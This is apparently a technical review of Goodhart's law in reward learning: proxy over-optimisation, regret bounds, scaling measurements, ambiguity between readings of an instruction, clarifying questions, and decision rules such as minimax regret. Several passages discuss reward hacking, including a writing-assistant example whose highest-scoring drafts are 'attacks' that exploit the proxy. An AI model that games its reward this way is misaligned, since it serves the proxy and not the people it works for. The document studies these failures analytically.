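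The proof considers all states whose utility is at least the chosen level. The second condition guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can still raise the proxy by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute to gain a little more of a rewarded one. This must push utility below the chosen level, because no state at or above that level has a higher proxy value.

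Without the second condition, optimisation may do no harm. If each extra unit of revenue always reduced diversity by one unit but was worth twice as much as the unit lost, maximising revenue would keep increasing total value.

### Low error and high regret

Developers usually check a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data. Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error on such data does not guarantee low regret once a system optimises the reward. In the writing assistant example, the proxy's average error is only 0.011, but the assistant loses nearly all the value it could have achieved.

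Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a lower bound on the regret. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on a model's ordinary answers. Let C measure how rarely the model gives the best answers, so that C = 100 if they make up 1% of its output. For any method of choosing answers, there is a true reward compatible with this error under which the regret is at least

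¼ × √C × ε.

With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.125 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 400. The square root appears because all the error may fall on the rare answers that matter. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 over all answers allows an error of 0.5 on the best 1%, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². More computing power does not lower the bound. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling first rose and then fell as n grew.

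Low error limits regret if optimisation cannot change the mix of cases too much. If optimisation makes no output more than k times as likely, the average error grows by at most a factor of k. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so with ten drafts the share of attacks is at most 10%.

Limiting the proxy's largest error also limits regret. The forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* shows that if the proxy is wrong by at most ε in every situation, the regret per step is at most 2ε, because the proxy can undervalue the best policy by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. It is even enough that the proxy doesn't undervalue the situations the best policy leads to or overvalue those the chosen policy leads to, however wrong it is in other situations.

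However, an error that is small relative to the largest reward may not be small relative to the average reward a policy can get. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives a little reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. As an invented example, suppose the real goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps to reach each time, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 for each step at the instrumental goal, the system will stay there for ever and never reach the real one. The largest error is only a twentieth of the largest reward, but the guarantee that regret is at most 10 per step, though true, is useless because no policy can average more than 0.1.

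### Walls and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. A policy's return is a linear function of its coordinates, so for each reward there is one direction in which the return rises fastest.

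Optimising a proxy can be compared to walking through a field with straight walls. The target increases towards the east, and the proxy increases fastest 60° north of east. In the open, each metre walked in the proxy's direction also takes the walker half a metre east. When the walker reaches a wall that runs 30° west of north, following it still gains half a metre in the proxy's direction for each metre walked, but now takes the walker half a metre west. Away from walls, optimising the proxy helps whenever the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. The walls therefore cause the decline in the target, which could start at any further wall the walker meets.

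If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, this picture leads to a rule for when to stop. A path at an angle φ to the proxy is at most φ + θ away from the target's direction, so it cannot reduce the true reward while φ + θ is below 90°. In terms of the proxy, optimisation should stop when

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain in open ground.

For θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall, where the gain drops from 1 to 0.5. If the designer knew the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and the walker could safely continue.

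Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for maximizing a policy's return under the worst reward within angle θ of the proxy. The objective equals the policy's distance in the proxy's direction minus tan θ times its sideways distance. With θ = 60°, one metre sideways cancels about 1.7 metres in the proxy's direction.

Experiments tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching paths. Each run blended a randomly drawn true reward with a second random reward to make ten proxies at different distances from the true one. Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would start to fall, even though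 most of the others would keep rising. Since the rewards were random, the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

The rule also depends on knowing the angle θ. If the designer's upper bound on θ is too low, stopping early may give no protection. Under ambiguous supervision, the bound has to be large enough to cover every reward in the identified set, and more data from the same channel will not reduce it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but accurate source, such as expert judgement.

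### Measurements with learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these effects in language models in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the data for training smaller proxy reward models. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence (K) between the optimised model's output and the original model's. The early gains in gold reward grew in proportion to √K. Best-of-n sampling with 100 drafts corresponds to a K of about 3.6 nats.

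Later work mostly refines this picture. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the problem was less severe with larger reward models, while the size of the optimised model mattered little across the two sizes tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline in true reward, but each round helps less than the one before. For a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows four patterns: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The survey cites this paper but describes an eventual decline as inevitable for these methods.

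Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. They treat the values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain over the original model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(ln M) by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M, because optimising further than the data support risks a decline. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion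 parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

In both sets of experiments, the gold model that supplied the labels also scored the results. The labels therefore depended on the target, and the proxies were wrong only because data and model size were limited. If the labels followed the literal reading and the designer meant the broad one, the same curve would describe success under the literal reading and would not show how much value the designer was losing.

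### Strong and limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Their lower bound is a product of two factors. One grows as good outcomes become rarer, and the other grows as it becomes less likely that an agent can bring about any particular outcome, because the proxy then has to cover many alternatives.

Suppose that optimising an arbitrary reward would achieve a value of 0.001, that anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and that each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. The first factor is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger, because describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover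 millions of such outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about the others. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. A learner that already has a general concept of harm might need much less information, and the theorem does not cover that case.

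More encouragingly, they also prove that with any positive amount of information, some proxy improves on the uninformed starting point if the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. This requires only that some policies that look equally good at the start may turn out better than others. The writing assistant did best with ten drafts for a similar reason.

### Harmless proxies

Whether strong optimisation does harm depends on what produces the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study what happens to G as the threshold m that M must exceed rises. They call Goodhart's law *benign* if the goal keeps rising to its maximum even though the proxy stops indicating which of the top cases are better. It is *weak* if the goal stays below some limit short of its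 maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum.

If G and ξ are normally distributed around zero with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among cases above the threshold is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

| Variance of the goal | Variance of the discrepancy | Covariance | Change in the goal per point of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +0.2 |
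| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal rises without limit if it varies more than the discrepancy does, as in the first row. The second row shows that this condition is not necessary. In the third row, large discrepancies tend to accompany bad outcomes, and optimisation makes outcomes worse.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an intuition for the benign rows. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high score is therefore far more likely to combine a fairly high goal with a fairly high discrepancy than to come from an extreme value of either.

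Heavy-tailed discrepancies do not force this compromise. Their extreme values are much less rare, so the highest scores come mostly from huge discrepancies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large discrepancies also tend to occur where the goal is low, and the average goal falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m² or another power of the threshold m.

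Comparing variances is a safe test only if the distributions are normal. In the writing assistant example, the discrepancy has about a seventh of the variance of the true value and never exceeds 1.1, so it has no heavy tail. The true value still collapses, because the discrepancy is zero for almost every draft and large for the few ranked highest.

### Betting on the likeliest objective

If the ambiguity cannot be resolved, optimising the most likely candidate may be the best available choice. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues this in *When Goodharting is optimal*, using the example of a robot that can move one square left or right each turn along a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives 1 point for each turn in the left-hand square, and the other gives 1 point for each turn in the right-hand square. The middle square gives nothing under either. Suppose the first reward is 51% likely.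 Going left and staying there earns 0.51 points per turn on average. Moving back and forth without pausing earns only 0.25 under either reward, because the robot spends half its turns in the middle and a quarter at each end.

Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed in advance to the rule that sends it left, if either reward was equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one. The rule would have given them an even chance of earning 1 per turn, which is better than a certain 0.25. This makes choosing the left less reckless than it looks, even though a difference of two percentage points decides it.

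The argument requires that no action does well under both candidates, but in the writing assistant example, some actions do. The best ordinary draft out of 500 is worth almost 1 under either reading, while an attack is worth 1.1 under the literal reading and 0 under the other. A designer 90% sure of the literal reading would expect 0.99 from an attack, slightly less than from the ordinary draft. The assistant should therefore maximise the average value of its output across the two readings, weighted by their probabilities, which means avoiding attacks until the literal reading is about 91% likely.

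It also requires that returns do not diminish. Suppose the value of t turns in a square is √t, and ignore the time spent moving. If the robot spends 100 turns on the left, the expected value is 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. If it spends 50 turns on each side, the value is about 7.1 whichever reward is correct. Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart effects partly because their values have diminishing returns. Twice as much friendship, for example, would not make up for a world without fun.

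The candidate rewards must also be on comparable scales, or one that uses large numbers will dominate. If the right-hand reward gave 100 per turn, the robot would go right even if that reward had only a 2% chance of being correct. Most importantly, the true objective must be among the candidates, and the learner must not give it a low probability for being complex. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. The argument also assumes that the robot can learn nothing more about which reward is correct.

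*All I know is Goodhart* adds that a designer who suspects a Goodhart effect already knows something about the proxy's error. If errors in both directions were equally likely, they would cancel out and maximising the proxy would be optimal. But suppose a nail factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal. The true goal may well be nails, and maximising pieces of metal would then produce very few of them. With the opposite error, the true goal would be twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the agent should not simply maximise the proxy. However, this knowledge isn't enough to work out where the agent should stop. In the example with x and y, the stopping point depends on the value of y and the size of the shared resources, and neither can be learned from the records.

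## Ways to lower the floor or act despite it

A designer who faces an error floor can look for information that distinguishes between the remaining readings, or make the best choice possible while several remain.

### A test for remedies

New information can lower the floor only if its result is more likely under some of the remaining readings than under others. The table applies this test to the moderation example, where the literal and broad readings differ on 20% of comments and the floor is 10%.

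| New information | Does the result depend on the reading? | Lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A million more labels from the target-blind model | No | 10% |
| The designer's answer about plain insults | No, it is "toxic" either way | 10% |
| The designer's answer about sarcastic attacks, right 90% of the time | Yes | 2% |
| The same answer, always right | Yes | 0% |

The floor is (D/2)(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance. An answer that is right 90% of the time has a distance of 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the original floor. A fully reliable answer has a distance of 1, which removes the floor. Even a million target-blind labels have a distance of 0, so they don't lower the floor.

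One answer can settle a fifth of all comments because each of the two readings treats all sarcastic attacks alike. If the designer might want some sarcastic attacks removed and others published, with no rule a learner could infer, each answer would settle only one comment.

Query routing and combined data sources have to pass the same test.

### Questions about disputed cases

The most direct remedy is to ask the user what they mean. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) study how a language model can choose useful questions. In one example, the model is told to write a program that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the program could return 4, 3, 5, keeping one copy of each number, or just 3. Asking the user what the program should return for this list would show which version they want.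 Asking about the list 1, 2, 3 would not, because both versions return it unchanged.

If all the remaining solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. With eight solutions left, an even split gives 1 bit of information, while a question that separates one solution from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. Asking the user to pick from all eight gives 3 bits, but the user has to read all of them.

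In Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, the model writes a sample of possible solutions and five possible questions. It works out which answer each solution implies for each question, then asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests before any questions and after four.

| Programming benchmark and model | Type of question | No questions | Questions the model thought of directly | Questions chosen by the method |
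|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | 44% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | 70% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | Open | 35% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Resolving ambiguity accounts for only part of the improvement. Each answer also gives the model a worked example and a test for its own programs, which help even when the instruction is clear.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 had to guess an animal by asking questions. After ten questions, it scored 6.2 out of 10 when it chose questions by treating all candidates as equally likely, and 4.1 when it weighted them by its own probabilities. Those probabilities were apparently a poor guide to the correct animal.

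The method can only generate questions about differences that appear in its sample. If every solution the model writes follows the literal reading, a question about sarcasm will seem worthless, because all the solutions give the same answer. If a model is consistent for no good reason, as Qwen was with the paraphrased prompt, the method would not detect that a question is needed. Kobalczyk and colleagues also assume truthful answers. In the coding experiments, a reference program supplied the answers, but a real user might answer wrongly or not know.

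### Knowing when to ask

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system can tell when it needs to ask a question. The tests were in operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan things like production and deliveries. A planner might report a factory's regular capacity but forget to mention scheduled overtime. Even if the model were solved correctly, the resulting plan would outsource orders that the factory could have filled.

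She and her colleagues call an error recoverable if every specification compatible with the description implies the same correction. The correct value is then an identified feature, even if other parts of the problem remain open. For example, describing a budget as "approximately 80" suggests that the figure may be wrong, but doesn't show that the correct figure is 100. The error is recoverable if another sentence gives the exact total.

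Language models wrote the descriptions and inserted the errors. Of the 414 test descriptions, 323 contained at least one error that nobody could correct without asking. A checking model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each description was sufficient and was right 82.9% of the time, while always asking would have been right 78.0% of the time. It accepted 94 descriptions without a question, but 37 of these lacked necessary information.

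She and colleagues estimate that asking clarifying questions raised the share of correctly solved problems from 47.1% to 73.2%, and that perfect decisions about when to ask would have raised it to 76.8%. Both estimates combine results from separate runs, and simulated users answered the questions.

A system can also get the right answer but damage something else. In one test, the repair model had no instructions to preserve the rest of the description. It corrected 99.4% of the missing facts, but only 84% of the complete descriptions were right.

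The best alignment model in the study, a tuned version of Qwen3-32B, corrected 80.4% of the unrecoverable errors without asking. It had trained on descriptions from the same generator, so it may have learned how that generator tends to distort a problem, and real users may make different mistakes.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another, so demonstrations in a new environment can help tell them apart. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) show in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how quickly this can work if the learner chooses the tasks.

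Suppose each state is worth between −1 and 1, compared with a neutral state worth 0. The learner lets the person either stay where they are or move to the neutral state for good, and adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays in a heated discussion for a bonus of 0.5 per step, the discussion itself is worth at least −0.5 per step to them, and if they leave, it is worth at most that. The learner picks each bonus to halve the remaining range, so ten demonstrations are enough to find the value to within 0.001. Each demonstration covers all states at once, so more states do not require more demonstrations.

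Only a constant added to every state's reward remains unknown, and it would not change the best behaviour in any task. The result relies on the normative assumptions that the person always chooses the best option and values the bonus as the learner intends.

Amin and colleagues also consider the case where the learner cannot choose its tasks. The person gives a demonstration only when the learner's plan falls short by more than ε. With d unknown rewards, the number of corrections is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), and some sequences of tasks force at least on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections. The learner may still never identify the reward. If the same task keeps returning, it can copy the first demonstration without knowing the reason for it, and it learns nothing about the reward from a task in which every action has the same consequences.

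Often a designer can choose only from a limited set of environments. Picking the most informative one at each step then comes close to the best possible choice, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that a second environment removes. For example, if every route through a building has the same number of stairs, no comparison of routes will show how much someone dislikes stairs. Comparing routes in a second building, where one route has a lift instead of stairs, would show it.

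In the experiments, a teacher chose environments and feedback step by step to rule out as many wrong rewards as possible. Each run had 50 small simulated environments, ten of which were kept for testing. The learned reward had zero or near-zero regret in the test environments, while random feedback with the same budget left more regret. The teacher typically used four to twelve environments. Random teaching used only slightly more, so the choice of feedback probably mattered more than the number of environments.

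However, the teacher already knew the true reward and used it to pick the feedback. The experiments show that a few well-chosen environments can contain enough information, but they don't show that designers could find these environments before working out what they want.

### Outside checks

Some answers can be checked without asking anyone, for instance by running code. Whether this lowers the floor depends on the target. An independent calculation can settle the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. But running the two programs that remove duplicates shows only that they give different results on the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, not which result the user wanted.

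Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that learning from people alone always leaves an error floor and that outside signals can lower it. By the test above, the second claim holds if the outside signal contains information about the target that the human feedback lacks.

The first claim is much weaker than it looks, because the main theorem assumes the gap that it concludes. It assumes that every rule that best fits the human feedback is worse than the best possible rule by at least some γ > 0, and concludes that a learner which fits the feedback perfectly will be worse by at least γ. The D/2 theorem instead derives its gap from two targets that produce the same data. Rodriguez Dominguez also counts random labelling mistakes as a source of the permanent floor, although enough data can average such mistakes out.

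Another of his theorems is false. It states that optimising a biased utility must lose true utility unless the bias is the same for every policy. Suppose two policies have true utilities of 3 and 1, and the bias doubles these to 6 and 2. The bias is 3 for the first policy and 1 for the second, but the first is still the best, so optimising the biased utility loses nothing. The proof relies on a symmetry that does not hold.

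The experiments do not support the theory well either. In one experiment, reward models trained on human comparisons had to predict which of two answers people preferred. Mixing in a second signal raised their accuracy, but every score was below the 50% expected from guessing.

| Reward model | Human labels only | Best mixture | Human labels only, with every prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
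| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% | 60.1% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% | 55.9% |

The human-only models scored so far below chance that reversing their predictions would have beaten every mixture. This suggests a fault in the experiment, and the mixtures may have scored higher only because they were closer to guessing. The second signal was also a weak outside check, since it was the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, gave to each answer. With 8,000 training comparisons, human labels alone did better than the mixture for all three models.

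In a test on school mathematics problems, the outside signal was whether the answer matched the answer key. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 100% as the answer key replaced the human-based score, which shows only that someone with the key can mark the answers. On HumanEval, the outside signal was again perfect, but an equal mixture of the two scores reached 48.1%, the same as the human-based score alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how he rescaled the scores before combining them. If the learner's formula discards the outside signal, the signal does not help, even when it separates the readings.

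### Several hypotheses at once

A learner can prepare for new information by keeping more than one hypothesis. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could label every training picture correctly by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which of the two the designer wanted it to recognise.

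Lee and colleagues train several classifiers that share most of one network. All of them must fit the training labels, but their predictions on new, unlabelled pictures should be statistically independent. They require independence rather than maximum disagreement because a classifier could always predict the opposite of another while relying on the same feature. The learner then requests labels for the pictures on which the classifiers differ most and keeps the most accurate classifier. In tasks where a misleading feature fitted the training labels perfectly, this method did better with four new labels than two standard retraining methods did with 128.

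Requesting labels for randomly chosen cases wastes labels on cases that nobody disputes. In the moderation example, a random sample of ten comments has an 11% chance of including no sarcastic attack.

The method works only if the hypotheses differ on some of the unlabelled cases and the new labels come from someone whose answers depend on the target. If the labels came from the labelling model, whose answers don't depend on the target, the learner would efficiently pick the hypothesis that matches that model's labelling patterns.

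Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer what a language model was trained to optimise by comparing its answers with those of the original model. They keep a probability distribution over possible rewards and flag prompts on which the rewards that remain plausible conflict. These prompts are natural candidates for human review.

Bou and colleagues also track the overall spread of the distribution, measured as the logarithm of the product of the variances. This can be misleading because the spread can shrink while some weights remain as uncertain as before. Suppose that two unknown weights each start with a variance of 1 and that the data concern only the first. As the first weight's variance falls to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the measure falls from 0 to −4.6 and then to −9.2, although the second weight still has the distribution the auditor assumed at the start.

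### Three rules for choosing

Sometimes the moderator has to act before anyone can answer. Suppose it can publish a sarcastic comment, publish it behind a warning that readers must click through, or remove it. The values in the table are invented.

| Action | Value if the designer meant the literal reading | Value if the designer meant the broad reading | Average if the literal reading is 80% likely | Worst case | Largest regret |
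|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 10 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 5 |
| Warning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 | **2** |
| Remove | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | **4** | 6 |

An action is *dominated* if another action is at least as good under both readings and better under one. The moderator could rule out a dominated action, but no action here is dominated. Manski notes that decision theorists agree on ruling out dominated actions and that the hard part is choosing among the rest.

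The three most common rules each select a different action here. *Expected value* weights the readings by their probabilities and selects publishing. *Maximin* selects removal, the action with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* measures how far each action falls short of the best one under each reading and selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. That action is the warning, which is never more than 2 points below the best.

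Choosing by expected value requires a prior, and the best choice can depend on it. Publishing is best if the literal reading is more than 60% likely, the warning if it is between 33% and 60%, and removal if it is below 33%. If nothing supports the 80% figure, the decision rests on a guess. Target-blind labels cannot supply this probability, but a survey of designers who gave similar instructions might.

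The designer may be able to give a range of probabilities instead. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes rules that judge each action by its worst average over such a range. If the probability of the literal reading is between 65% and 90%, publishing is best whatever the exact figure. If it is between 50% and 90%, the worst averages are 5 for publishing, 5.5 for the warning and 4.1 for removal, so such a rule selects the warning. With a range from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes maximin.

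Maximin needs no prior, but it can be far too cautious. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls it "intentionally ultra-conservative". *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives an example of a planner who knows how well people do under the current policy but has only a vote to judge a new one by. Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 70% vote for the change. The 30% who voted against it might end up with nothing and the others might gain almost nothing, so the worst case is worse than today. Maximin therefore keeps the current policy, and would do so even if 99% voted for the change.

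Minimax regret also counts what the planner could lose by refusing the change. Keeping the current policy could lose up to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while changing it could lose at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the rule selects the change. Karwowski and colleagues' worst-case reward training, by contrast, is a form of maximin and is similarly cautious.

The main objection to minimax regret is that it gives every reading on the list full weight, however unlikely. Adding a reading under which removal is 100 points better than anything else would make the rule select removal, even if hardly any designer would intend that reading.

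### Asking, deferring and abstaining

The payoff table also shows how much it is worth to ask which reading is right. If the literal reading is 80% likely, publishing has an average value of 8. If the moderator first learned which reading was right, it would earn 10 in 80% of cases and 5 in the rest, an average of 9. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 1 point per comment.

A less reliable answer may be worth nothing if it can't change which action is best. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) describes the range of beliefs for which each action is best. If an adviser's opinion could only move the moderator's belief from 80% to 70% or 90%, publishing would still be best, so paying for the opinion would be a waste.

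Instead of choosing, the moderator can refer a disputed comment to a person. If an error costs 1 and a referral costs c, a coin toss on each disputed comment costs 0.5 on average. The lowest average cost per comment that a moderator can guarantee with target-blind labels is

D × min(½, c).

With D = 20% and c = 0.1, the guaranteed loss is 0.02, compared with 0.10 without referrals. If a referral adds more than half as much loss as an error, allowing referrals does not lower the guaranteed loss.

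This calculation assumes that the moderator recognises every disputed comment and that the reviewer knows what the designer wants. If the moderator recognised only half of the disputed comments and tossed a coin for the others, the loss would be 0.06. A reviewer who has only the original instruction would be another target-blind labeller.

Abstaining also affects the outcome. If a comment waits a week for review and the conversation lasted an hour, the delay has in effect removed the comment, so the payoff table needs a separate row for the delay.

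Referring individual comments loses points every time, but an answer about the policy can apply to all later comments of the same kind. If a thousand sarcastic comments are still to come and the answer is worth 1 point for each, the designer should be willing to give up as many as 1,000 points to settle the question.

### When the true reading is not on the list

All three rules can fail if the designer meant something that nobody listed. Suppose the moderator could also publish the comment with a public reminder to be civil. The reminder is worth 7 under the literal reading and 2 under the broad one, so the warning, worth 8 and 3, dominates it. An analyst who considers only these two readings will discard the reminder.

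But perhaps the designer wanted users to see that attacks get a response. Under this third reading, the reminder might be worth 10, the warning 3, publishing 2 and removal 0. Across all three readings, the largest regrets are 3 for the reminder, 7 for the warning, 8 for publishing and 10 for removal. Minimax regret now selects the reminder, which the shorter list ruled out.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses how a list of possibilities that is too short wrongly rules out actions, while one that is too long keeps actions that should have been ruled out. It proposes giving each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 that measures how fully it belongs on the list. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Minimax regret then multiplies the regret under each possibility by its degree of membership.

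They also add a residual entry for possibilities nobody thought of. This entry is useful only if the decision maker limits how good or bad each action could be in that case. For the original three actions, a designer might reason that a removed comment can be restored, while the harm from a published one may be permanent.

| Action | Possible value under an unlisted reading | Largest regret under an unlisted reading | Largest regret overall, residual weight 1 | Largest regret overall, residual weight 0.1 |
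|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | −10 to 10 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Warning | −4 to 8 | 14 | 14 | **2** |
| Remove | 3 to 6 | 7 | **7** | 6 |

If the residual entry has full weight, the rule selects removal, the action whose worst surprise is mildest. At a weight of 0.1, it selects the warning, as it did without the entry. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.43.

The data don't determine that weight or the limits, so in the moderation example the weight has the same weakness as an unsupported prior. Dominitz and Manski chose the term "degree of membership" partly because words such as "credibility" have no agreed interpretation, and they leave it to future research whether decision makers find the idea useful.

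New information can reveal a missing reading if the question allows answers outside the listed ones. A designer who must choose between "toxic" and "safe" cannot say that they want a reminder. Their answer would look like support for one of the two listed readings, and a learner that assigned the third reading zero initial probability would never detect the mistake. An open question, or an option to reject both labels, would let the designer indicate that neither reading is right.
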